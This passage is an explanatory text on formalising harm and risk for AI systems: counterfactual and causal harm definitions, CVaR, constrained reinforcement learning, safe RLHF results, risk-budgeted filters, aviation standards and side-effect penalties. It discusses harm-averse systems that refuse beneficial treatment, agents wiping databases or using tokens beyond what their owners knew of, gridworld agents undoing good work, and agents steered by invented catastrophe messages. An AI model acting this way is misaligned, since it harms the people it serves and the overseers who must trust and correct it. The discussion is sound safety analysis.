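A simpler way to make a system prefer treatment 1 is to score a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. The system would then need no counterfactuals. This works in the example, but Richens and colleagues prove that no score of this kind works under all conditions.

They call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome. Expected utility is factual, and so is a reward based on people's ratings of what the system did. They prove that for every factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which maximising that objective can be needlessly harmful. "Needlessly" means that another action would have been at least as good for the person on average and done less harm. Retraining the system after the change does not remove the problem.

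The theorem assumes that the system has at least two actions besides the default, and that for any two of these actions, the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of the other. It also assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

The main step of the proof compares two treatments with the same expected utility across two imagined worlds. Each treatment's survival rate is the same in both worlds, but the first treatment does more harm in one world and the second does more harm in the other. A factual objective depends only on survival rates, so it gives each treatment the same score in both worlds. Whichever treatment it favours is therefore more harmful than the alternative in one of them.

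A system that maximises the harm-penalised utility is guaranteed to avoid needlessly harmful actions only if its causal model is correct. The two worlds in the proof produce identical outcome data, so a system retrained on that data could not determine which world it is in. The theorem shows that a bad change exists but doesn't estimate how often one would occur. Richens and colleagues conclude that systems with factual objectives can't robustly avoid harm, but their proof shows that the same is true of systems with counterfactual objectives if they have only outcome data.

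### What a trial cannot measure

Any clinical trial has the same limitation. Suppose a trial finds that 50% of untreated patients survive and 80% of treated ones do. Each patient is in only one of the two groups, so nobody can observe what would have happened to that patient in the other.

If 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with it, the share whom the treatment kills could be anywhere from zero to 20%. It can't be higher, because those patients must be among the 20% who die with treatment. At one extreme, the treatment saves 30 of every 100 patients and kills nobody. At the other, it saves all 50 who would have died and kills 20 who would have lived. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because even an infinitely large trial would leave the whole range open.

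A structural causal model fills the gap with a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes, including unobserved causes. In the model of Richens and colleagues, half the patients are robust enough to survive without treatment, 40% resist treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. These traits determine what would happen to each patient under every treatment. Treatment 2 harms only the patients who are both robust and allergic, who make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the total.

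Multiplying the two figures is correct only if robustness and the allergy are independent. If only robust patients had the allergy, treatment 2 would harm 20% of patients, and if no robust patients had it, treatment 2 would harm nobody. The survival rates would be the same in either case, so the 10% in the example depends on assuming independence.

Researchers can sometimes find evidence for such an assumption. If a blood test could identify robust patients in advance, a trial could include only them. Nearly all of them would survive without treatment, so extra deaths in the treated group would have to be harm. Richens and colleagues also point to neural networks that learn approximate causal models, for example to generate the brain scan that a patient with multiple sclerosis would have had without the disease. But a convincing scan of a healthy brain is only weak evidence that this patient's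 brain would have looked like the one in the scan.

When no good model is available, they suggest using the largest harm the data allow. This never understates the harm, but it assigns 20% to both treatments and so misses the difference the method was meant to capture. It can also be far too cautious. With λ = 2, both treatments score 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, while no treatment scores 0.5. The system would therefore withhold treatment 1, even though it harms nobody and saves 30 patients in every 100.

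### Choosing the default

Even a perfect causal model doesn't determine what to compare an action with. Suppose Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would have been happier with the clubs, so the comparative account, taken literally, implies that she harmed him. Most people would say that she merely failed to benefit him.

Richens and colleagues answer that the natural default here is for Alice to keep her clubs, so keeping them can't harm Bob, because an action can't be harmful compared with itself. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand the clubs over, and keeping them harms him. Similarly, a doctor who ignores the guidelines and leaves a patient untreated harms the patient compared with the default of standard care, while a passer-by with no duty to help does no harm by doing nothing, because doing nothing is the default.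 These verdicts seem right, but they depend on a judgement about what people owe each other, which the formula takes as an input.

The default also affects what a system does. In the earlier pneumonia example, a missed case was 99 times as bad as an unneeded treatment, so the decision threshold was 1%. Suppose the system is also harm-averse, with λ = 1, so that harm counts double. If the default is to send patients home, an unneeded treatment is a harm and counts as 2, so the threshold rises to 2 / (2 + 99), or about 2%. If the default is to treat, sending home someone with pneumonia is a harm and counts as 198, so the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 198), or about 0.5%. A patient with a 1% risk would go home under the first default and get treatment under the second, although the probabilities and the original 99-to-1 ratio are the same.

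### Harm that would have happened anyway

A standard philosophical objection to the comparative account is pre-emption. In one example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. The comparative account implies that Alice didn't harm Bob, because he is no worse off than he would have been, but she obviously did harm him.

Richens and colleagues deal with this by measuring harm along selected causal paths. They compare the theft with a world in which Alice does not steal and Eve still does nothing, as in the actual case. Bob would have kept his clubs in that world, so Alice's direct harm to him is the loss of the clubs.

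Ignoring the second threat is not always right. Suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Compared with a world in which neither woman acts, Alice harmed Bob, but compared with what Eve would have done, Alice spared him a worse death. Now suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. The causal equations are the same as in the shooting, but most people would say that Alice harmed Bob here. Richens and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of harm, direct and total, and that the person asking has to decide which one matters.

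Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that this gives whoever builds the model too much freedom to choose paths that produce the desired verdict. They instead define harm through causation and replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being against which to judge the outcome. An action harms a person if the outcome is worse for her than the default utility and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

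Their test for causation lets the analyst hold some actual facts fixed. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. But the cannonball killed nobody, and if the analyst holds that fact fixed, Batman would have lived without the heart attack. So the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

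The default utility distinguishes harming someone from failing to help them. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for setting the default. They regard disagreements about it as real moral disagreements that a definition should not hide.

They also apply the definition to a self-driving car that detects a stationary car 8 seconds ahead. The manufacturer's standard allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so the car doesn't alert him. It steers into a safety fence and injures him, but a collision would have injured him much more. Suppose Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 after hitting the fence and 0 after a collision, and that the default is 1. If the analyst holds fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary one, Bob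 would have been unhurt had his car not steered into the fence, so the definition counts steering as harming him.

Beckers and colleagues say that an act causes "strict harm" only if the alternative would not actually have turned out worse. Here it would have, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If the model includes an alert as a third option, and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. Whether the car counts as having strictly harmed Bob therefore depends on which actions the designers thought to include.

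The two groups also criticise each other's defaults. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If the guidelines set the default action, the doctor did the patient no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a baseline and need not be the recommended action. If the baseline is no treatment, the doctor did harm the patient.

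They respond with a case in which a soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays where he is, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If the analyst holds fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired, a rescue would have succeeded. The causal definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although nothing the officer could have done would have saved him.

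Richens and colleagues make a similar point about medicine. A later version of the causal definition measures harm by comparing each patient's outcome with the best available alternative. In the example with two treatments, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 16% of patients would die with treatment 1 but live with treatment 2. Treatment 1 would therefore count as harmful, even though it never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment would. Searching every alternative and every set of facts to hold fixed also takes too long when there are many variables. Beckers and colleagues expect models of harm to be small enough for this not to matter. That is plausible for a court investigating one crash, but less so for a program that chooses doses.

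### The price of avoiding harm

Harm aversion can lead a system to choose a treatment under which more patients die. Suppose one treatment has a survival rate of 85% and harms 10% of patients, while another has a survival rate of 80% and harms nobody. If the weight on harm, λ, is 1, the first scores 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75 and the second scores 0.80. The system chooses the second, and five more patients in every hundred die than under the first. It would make the same choice for any λ above 0.5.

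More people will die under a rule that sometimes picks a treatment with a lower survival rate than under one that always picks the treatment with the highest. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, call this perhaps the most serious problem with using counterfactual harm in health policy. They contrast it with an "interventionist" approach, which means judging treatments only by results that an experiment can show. They also quote Dawid and Senn, who consider the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided".

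Mueller and Pearl, who defend counterfactual reasoning in medicine, objected to the suggestion that a rational decision maker could do without it. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, replied that the counterfactual and interventionist approaches always agree about harm, so their supporters and opponents would make equivalent decisions in "uncontroversial settings". The choice between treatments 1 and 2 is presumably not such a setting. An experiment would show that each treatment raises survival from 50% to 80%, so an interventionist would have no reason to prefer either, but a harm-averse system would choose treatment 1.

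The critics have the stronger case from the patient's point of view. If half of untreated patients survive, the treatment with the 85% survival rate saves 45 patients in every hundred and kills 10, while the other saves 30 and kills nobody. A patient who can't know which group she would be in has an 85% chance of living with the first treatment and an 80% chance with the second. Unless she thinks dying from a treatment is much worse than dying from a disease, she should want the first treatment, which a harm-averse system would refuse on her behalf.

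Harm aversion is easier to defend when the people harmed do not benefit or never agreed to the risk. The people who received false Robodebt letters, for example, gained nothing from the debts the scheme was meant to recover. People may also care about who caused a loss. Alice might reasonably mind a loss more if her assistant caused it by overriding her choice than if the market fell.

A very small λ avoids most of the downside. Even λ = 0.001 makes a system choose treatment 1 over treatment 2, without causing more deaths, because their survival rates are equal. A large λ can be disastrous. If treatment 2 were the only one available, setting λ to 100, as in the aripiprazole example, would give it a score of 0.8 − 100 × 0.1 = −9.2, compared with 0.5 for doing nothing. The system would leave everyone untreated, and 30 more patients in every hundred would die.

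### Inferring a system's view of harm from what it does

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an inspector who can observe only a system's behaviour could infer about the harm the system predicts its actions will cause. They assume that the system acts as if it had a causal model of the world, but make no claim about how it works inside. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the effect of each action in the setting where the inspector observes the system. The system's "perceived harm" is whatever harm the model implies.

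Under these assumptions, the inspector knows the outcome statistics that the system's model must match, and so faces the same identification problem as the clinical trial. If 50% of patients survive under the default and 80% with the treatment, the perceived harm can be anywhere from 0 to 20%. (The formula printed in the paper gives 30% to 50%, which contradicts its own definition of harm and appears to be a mistake. Those are the limits on the share of patients who would survive either way.)

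The paper's introduction says that nobody can infer perceived harm from behaviour alone, but a later section says that an approximate inference is possible. How close the approximation is depends on the survival rate. If 99% of treated patients survive, the perceived harm is at most 1%, which may be all the inspector needs to know. If 80% survive, the range is too wide to be of much use. Two systems that maximise survival could both give the treatment even if one's model implies that it kills one patient in ten and the other's implies that it kills nobody, and the inspector would see no difference between them.

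## Losses that are rare and extreme

Harm aversion did not reliably stop Alice's assistant from multiplying her investment by 20, because a large enough expected gain outweighs a fixed penalty on expected harm. Expected gain and expected harm are both averages, and an average can look acceptable even when a disastrous loss is possible.

### Looking at the worst outcomes

Suppose an office backs up its files every night. Under policy A, an employee spends one minute checking the backup. Under policy B, nobody checks it, and once in a thousand nights the office loses data that take 900 minutes to recreate. A's expected loss is 1 minute a night and B's is 0.001 × 900 = 0.9 minutes, so a system that minimises expected loss chooses B.

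That may be right if the units are minutes of office work, since B would save about 1,000 minutes over ten thousand nights. It is harder to defend if the 900 units are injuries in a single crash, or a debt that closes the company before the savings add up.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss within the worst stated fraction of outcomes. In a typical thousand nights under B, the worst 1% are ten nights, one with a loss of 900 and nine with no loss, so the CVaR is 90. Under A it is 1. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, gave a practical way to minimise this figure for investments, and noted that it also works outside finance. For a loss L and a worst fraction α,

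CVaR = the smallest value, over all numbers η, of η + (average of max(0, L − η)) / α

For B, η = 0 gives 0 + 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, and η = 10 gives 10 + 0.89 / 0.01 = 99. No η gives less than 90. A program can use the formula without first working out which outcomes are the worst.

An older measure, value at risk, is the smallest loss that a policy exceeds at most 1% of the time. Policy B's value at risk is zero, however large its loss on the one bad night in a thousand.

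| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 | 0.9 |
| Value at risk, 1% | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 90 |
| Worst outcome | 1 | 900 |

Someone has to choose the fraction, just as someone has to choose a cost ratio. B's CVaR is 9 for the worst 10% of nights and 900 for the worst 0.1%, and the two policies have the same CVaR for the worst 90%.

Wald's worst-case rule, in its simplest form, chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, which here is A, checking the backup. It would still choose A if the data loss happened once in a billion nights, even though B's CVaR for the worst 1% would then fall to 0.00009, well below A's. The rule is useful when nobody can estimate the probabilities, but it ignores estimates when they are available. It also often can't rank the options. A car might kill someone on any route, for example, so every route has the same worst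 outcome.

### A limit in place of a price

Designers can also set a limit on a loss instead of weighing it against rewards. In a constrained Markov decision process, a system takes a series of actions, each of which earns a reward, may cause a loss, and changes the situation the system faces next. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected loss stays under the limit. Eitan Altman set out the theory of these processes in a 1999 book.

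A common way to solve the problem is to maximise

reward − λ × (cost − cap)

where λ, the multiplier, is a number that the training program adjusts. It rises while the average cost is above the cap and falls while the cost is below it. At any moment, λ acts as a price for each unit of cost.

Suppose a delivery robot travelling at s kilometres an hour earns $12s an hour and does s² units of expected harm. A cap of 9 units limits it to 3 km/h, at which it earns $36 an hour. Charging the owner $2 per unit of harm leads to the same speed, because the owner's net earnings, 12s − 2s², are highest at s = 3. The $2 price is also roughly what the owner would gain for each extra unit the cap allowed, since raising the cap from 9 units to 10 would bring in about $1.95 more an hour.

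Suppose earnings double to $24 × s. Under the fixed price the robot speeds up to 6 km/h and causes 36 units of harm, while under the cap it stays at 3 km/h. Speeding up is correct if a unit of harm really is worth $2 and the higher earnings reflect a real benefit to customers. The cap is better if the people on the pavement never agreed to trade their safety for deliveries.

Capping expected harm and putting a price on it also lead to different behavior when the choice is all or nothing. Suppose a short route earns $3 more per trip than a long one and adds 2 units of expected harm, and the cap allows an average of 0.5 extra units per trip. The best policy under the cap is to take the short route on a quarter of trips. With a price on harm, the robot always takes the short route if the price is below $1.50 a unit and never takes it if the price is higher. At exactly $1.50, every mixture of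 the two routes scores the same. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits Altman with the general point that a capped problem may need a policy that chooses partly at random.

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues describe a similar failure for a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two areas. No fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that it learns to do so. They instead keep adjusting the multipliers while the robot works, so that it switches between policies and meets the requirements over time.

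Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, add the practical objection that a designer who wants a particular limit has to guess the fixed penalty that will produce it. In an experiment they replicated, halving a neural network's connections took seven full training runs with fixed penalties, while a method that adjusts the penalty during training can do it in one. They also argue that raising a limit is easier to recognize as a change to a requirement than lowering a penalty, which can pass for routine tuning. They concede that a model can stay within a limit on its training data and exceed it on new data.

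A third option is to penalize only the excess over the cap. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, show how large that penalty must be. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, a penalty of 100 per unit of excess keeps the best policy's expected harm score within 0.1 of the cap. In practice they used a moderate penalty not calculated this way.

A cap on expected loss does not help with the backups, because a cap of 0.95 minutes a night would allow policy B and forbid policy A. The designer has to cap something that the rare night affects, such as the CVaR or the probability of a large loss. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) deals with a cap on the probability of ever crossing a limit. Under such a cap, the system generally has to remember whether it has already crossed the limit, because only the first crossing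 counts.

### Training language models on their worst responses

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Safe RLHF, a version from 2023, learns a separate harm score and caps its average. A model can meet this cap even if a few of its responses are very harmful, as long as enough of the others are harmless.

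In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead compared the whole distribution of a model's harm scores with the distribution before this training, and could give extra weight to the worst scores. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model and tested it on prompts from a safety dataset. When the worst responses got extra weight, as in CVaR, 97% of responses were safe, compared with 93% under a cap on average harm and 55% before either kind of training. The worst responses were less harmful than under the average cap, but the average response was slightly more harmful and the model was less helpful. When the weight was concentrated on a single point of the distribution, as in value at risk, only 88% of responses were safe, and results varied widely between runs.

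These results use the same harm score that guided the training. When a different model compared answers to a separate set of harmful requests, it chose the CVaR version's answer in 29% of cases and the average cap's in 25%, a gap too small to show a difference.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that lets the user choose, after training, what fraction of the worst responses to focus on. Most of their tests used a very small model, with 70 million parameters. On a harm-reduction task, they averaged the scores of the worst 20% of responses, with higher scores being safer. A model trained on the worst 90% scored 5.6, while the adjustable model and one trained on the worst 10% both scored 8.5. An untrained model given the risk level in its prompt scored 1.0, so here too, stating the number had much less effect than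 training.

On that task, caution had almost no downside, because the model trained on the worst 10% also did well on average. When the task was to complete film reviews cheerfully, the cautious model seemed to do worse over most of the range, though the runs varied too much to be sure.

The tails in these studies are not rare. Liu and colleagues used tail fractions from 10% to 90%, and Chittepu and colleagues were reducing a failure that still happened in several responses out of a hundred. Training can only reduce losses that appear in the samples. If a model gives a disastrous answer once in a million responses, there is a 90% chance that 100,000 training samples contain none, and giving the worst samples more weight will then make no difference.

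### A risk budget for automatic decisions

A risk budget is a stated limit on how often a system may make a particular error. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (October 2026) tested whether fast automatic filters stay within such a limit. They mainly studied System One models, which return a score between 0 and 1 instead of writing text. A filter might use this score to decide whether to pass a prompt to a language model, or whether to discard a document from a search.

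In the first case, the budget limits the share of allowed prompts that are harmful. No human is available to review doubtful cases, so the filter blocks them. The aim is to allow as many prompts as the budget permits, because a filter that blocked everything would stay within any budget but be useless.

Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways of setting the threshold. The naive way is to trust the scores, so for a budget of 5% the filter allows every prompt with a score below 0.05. The second way uses past cases with known answers and picks the most permissive threshold that would have stayed within the budget. The third, Learn Then Test, also uses past cases, but accepts a threshold only if results that good would be unlikely if the true error rate were above the budget. The chance of accepting any threshold that exceeds the budget is then at most 10%. If no threshold passes, the filter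 blocks everything.

The experiments covered 47 pairings of a model with one of six datasets, each tested at six budgets from 5% to 50%, for a total of 282 settings. The table leaves out settings where a method found no threshold or the filter let nothing through.

| How the filter sets its threshold | Settings measured | Over budget | Average excess, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the scores | 250 | 42.0% | 7.09 |
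| Best threshold on past cases | 209 | 51.7% | 1.17 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.10 |

The second method went over budget most often, but usually only by a little. A threshold that only just met the budget on past cases has roughly an even chance of exceeding it on new ones. Trusting the scores led to far bigger errors. One model had a budget of 15%, but 61% of the prompts it allowed were harmful.

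Certification also had a drawback. No threshold passed in 129 of the 282 settings, including 37 of the 47 with a 5% budget. But certification sometimes allowed a more permissive filter. On one dataset with a 15% budget, the certified threshold let through 97% of harmless prompts, compared with 69% when trusting the scores.

The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble past ones. About half the cases in the test data were harmful or relevant, but a filter in ordinary use would receive a very different mixture. The error budget also counts every error equally, so letting through a rude message uses up as much of it as letting through instructions for a weapon.

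### Severity classes in safety engineering

US and European guidance for large aircraft sets stricter limits on failures with worse effects. A major failure, which noticeably reduces safety margins, may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a hazardous failure, which could kill a few people on board, and once in a billion hours for a catastrophic one, which would normally destroy the aircraft.

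Regulators based the figure of one in a billion on accident records rather than a comparison of harms. Airliners had once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and around a tenth of those came from failures in the aircraft's systems, which is one in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. If the aim were instead to allow the same expected loss from each class, the limits would imply that a catastrophe is 100 times as bad as a hazardous failure and 10,000 times as bad as a major one.

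ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, grades each hazard by severity (how badly it could injure people), exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm) and controllability (how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm). A hazard in the top class for all three gets level D, which requires the most rigorous design and testing. Lowering one factor by one class lowers the level by one. For example, a brake failure that could kill someone in everyday driving is level D if few drivers could handle it and level C if most could.

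In both industries, engineers weigh the loss when they design the machine, as Railway's did with the 48-hour timer. This method depends on the engineers' assumptions, and controllability is the weakest of them for automated driving. A car with no driver has nobody to correct it, and the crash in Tempe showed that designers can't rely much on a bored operator. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but much of Uber's software was working as its designers had intended when it failed to predict that a woman would cross the road. A later standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards of that kind.

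### What a clean record can show

A developer might try to show that a system meets one of these limits by running it without an accident. If each trial has an independent probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

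A run of 1,000 trials without an error supports an error rate below 0.3%. The same calculation, at 90% confidence, gives the smallest samples that Messoudi and Mansar's method can certify. For a 5% budget, the filter must allow at least 45 past cases, none of which contains an error.

To show a rate below one in a billion flight hours, an aircraft design would need 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both, such as a fault in a shared power supply, the rate is at least one in 10 million, a hundred times the limit.

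Software is harder to treat this way, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. DO-178C, the usual standard for aviation software, requires more thorough checking where a failure would be more severe, and doesn't assign programs a failure rate. The checking can include tracing each piece of code to a written requirement. Nobody can do this for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of learned numbers.

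That leaves testing, but even a large test can miss rare errors. If a developer runs a coding agent on 30,000 realistic tasks and it never wipes a live database, the true rate of that error is probably below 1 in 10,000. If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, it could still wipe up to 100 live databases daily.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble the work. A new version of the model, a new tool or a differently worded set of instructions can change the failure rate, so the developer can't assume the old count still applies. Customers may also use the agent in ways the tests left out. PocketOS's agent found a token with powers its owner didn't know about, and a test environment would include such a token only if its builders had thought to put one there.

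### Enormous losses with guessed probabilities

No feasible test can rule out a one-in-a-trillion risk, so a system that minimises expected loss has to rely on a guess about its probability. If the possible loss is large enough, that guess will determine the system's choice. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a wallet and threatens an unimaginably large harm if he doesn't get it.

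Suppose an agent is about to run a routine command, and stopping to ask would take 5 minutes. It reads a message claiming that the command could lead to the loss of 10¹⁸ minutes of human life, more than everyone alive has left. The agent gives this claim a probability of one in a trillion. The expected loss is still a million minutes, so it stops to ask. If a second message claims that stopping would cause the same disaster, and the agent gives that claim twice the probability, it must go ahead. Anyone who can get the agent to read a message can control it by inventing a large enough disaster.

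Conditional value at risk (CVaR) makes the problem worse, because the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes is 100 million minutes. The worst-case rule applies even if the story's probability is one in a trillion or less.

One reply is to cap the penalty. If no loss can count for more than a billion minutes, the first message adds 0.001 minutes to the expected loss and the agent ignores it. But a billion minutes is only about 24 lifetimes of 80 years, so the agent would treat the deaths of 24 people as no better than the deaths of everyone. A cap of 10¹⁵ minutes, or about 24 million lifetimes, would let the agent distinguish between larger disasters, but the message would then add 1,000 minutes to the expected loss and the agent would stop again.

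A cap on expected loss also fails, because for every available action someone can imagine a catastrophe so large that the expected loss exceeds the cap, even if the catastrophe is very unlikely. A cap on the probability of catastrophe works better. If the limit is one in a billion per task, a one-in-a-trillion chance of catastrophe is acceptable, however large the loss. Aviation treats catastrophic failures in roughly this way, and the designer doesn't have to decide whether one catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as another. The limit has to cover all the copies of a system together, because if a billion tasks a year each carry a one-in-a-billion risk, the expected number of catastrophes is one a year.

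Designers could also set a probability floor and treat anything less likely as impossible. The result then depends on how they divide up the possibilities. If there were a thousand different ways of causing a blackout, each with a probability of one in 10 billion, each would fall below a floor of one in a billion, although their combined probability would be 100 times the floor. Designers can avoid this by grouping outcomes by their effect before applying the floor, but someone still has to identify the thousand ways.

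A probability floor can also lead designers to ignore dangers they have never investigated, such as people crossing outside crosswalks in Uber's case. A low probability deserves trust if other people can check the reason for it, such as the use of two independent computers or an access token that cannot delete anything. When the danger is a story in a message, the agent has only its own guess at the probability, so a cap or a floor is a reasonable defence. Neither is reasonable when the best estimates of a catastrophe's probability range from one in a thousand to one in a trillion, because the answer then depends on which estimate the designer picks.

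## Losses that cannot be undone

Caps and floors deal with how large and how likely a loss is. It also matters whether anyone can reverse the loss, because people who can reverse a mistake can learn from it and try again. An action is irreversible if no available operation can restore the earlier state. This depends on the circumstances as well as the action. For example, deleting a file is irreversible if it was the only copy, but not if there is a backup.

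### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in future. A community that preserves the area can still develop it later, but it can't restore the area once it has been developed. Arrow and Fisher showed that if more information will arrive later, preserving the area has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected gains and losses leaves out. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk. They called this extra value quasi-option value, which people often shorten to option value.

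Suppose an agent is considering whether to delete an old file. If nobody needs the file, which has a probability of 99%, deleting it gains 10 minutes of people's time. If somebody does need it, deleting it loses 5,000 minutes. The expected result of deleting is

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 5,000 = 9.9 − 50 = −40.1

Keeping the file has a result of 0, so an agent that considers only these two actions will keep it. But suppose a 1-minute check would reveal whether anyone needs the file. The agent could then delete it only if nobody does, for an expected result of 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9.

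The check can be worth making even when deleting looks better than keeping. If the chance that somebody needs the file is only 0.1%, deleting has an expected result of 9.99 − 5 = 4.99, so an agent that compares only deleting and keeping will delete the file. Checking first would give 8.99. With these figures, checking beats immediate deletion whenever the chance that somebody needs the file is above 1 / 5,000, or 0.02%.

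Now suppose deleted files go to a recycle bin, and restoring one takes 20 minutes. With a 1% chance of a mistake, deleting without a check gives 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, which is better than the 8.9 from checking. The file is as valuable as before, but the check is no longer worth a minute because the mistake can now be undone.

Keeping a choice open is useful only if someone will learn something in the meantime. Waiting can also do irreversible harm, for example if a disk fills up and the server loses customers' orders. A rule against all irreversible actions would therefore be wrong as well as impractical.

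A program that minimises expected loss can handle this without any new principle, as long as its designers include checking among its actions and specify what the file is worth. But designers can't list everything an agent might damage.

### Penalties for side effects

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a numerical reward. If a robot's reward depends only on crossing a room quickly, the robot has no reason to go around a vase in its path. In 2018 and 2019, before companies were using language models as agents, researchers proposed two penalties to make an agent careful about things its designers had not mentioned.

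Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for each change that leaves the agent with fewer possible futures. The program compares the current state of the world with a baseline state, such as the one the agent started in. For every possible state s, it works out how easily the agent could reach s from each of the two. The penalty is the average loss of reachability:

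penalty = the average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s))

In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. Suppose a robot can stand in 5 places in a room with two vases, each either whole or broken. There are 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states, and the robot can reach all of them at the start. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only the 10 states in which that vase is broken. The penalty is the share of states it can no longer reach, which is 10 / 20 = 0.5. If it breaks both vases, it can reach only 5 states, and the penalty is 15 / 20 = 0.75.

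An older method checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline, so it gave the maximum penalty of 1 whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. The relative reachability penalty increases with the damage. But because it counts all states equally, breaking a third vase would add only 0.125, and breaking a priceless vase counts the same as breaking a jam jar. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, which again raises the question of who decides what matters.

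The choice of baseline can also make an agent behave badly:

| Baseline | What the current state is compared with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent prevents changes made by other people |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | The agent ignores damage that doing nothing would also have caused |

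Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first two problems in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Eating is irreversible, so an agent with the starting-state baseline took the sushi off the belt before the person could eat it. In another, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. An agent with the inaction baseline collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

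The stepwise baseline avoided both problems, but the program also had to simulate what would happen after each action, since a vase it puts on a conveyor belt breaks only later. The researchers illustrate a remaining flaw with a car on a winding road. If the driver did nothing, the car would crash and the driver's coffee would spill, so the penalty doesn't count coffee that the driver spills.

With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability passed all three main tests. In the third, the agent had to move a box without trapping it in a corner. An agent with no penalty failed this test but scored 0.8 and 0.98 out of 1 on the other two, so those two mostly show whether a penalty introduces new faults. The researchers chose the weight of each penalty by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which a real designer would not have in numerical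 form.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation compares what an agent could still achieve after an action with what it could achieve after doing nothing for one step. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) gave the agent extra goals, which could be random, and penalised any change in its ability to pursue them. Their reasoning resembles Arrow and Fisher's. They expect designers to make mistakes in the reward and correct them later, but a correction is useless if the agent has already broken the equipment.

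Suppose an agent has three extra goals, and after doing nothing it could earn 10, 6 and 4 points on them, a total of 20. After pushing a crate into a corner, it could earn 4, 6 and 2. The changes are 6, 0 and 2, which add up to 8, or 0.4 of the total. Multiplying this by the weight of 0.67 that the researchers used gives a penalty of 0.27. If the agent instead pushed the crate aside, where it is still movable, it might be able to earn 9, 6 and 5. Those changes add up to 2, so the penalty is 0.07.

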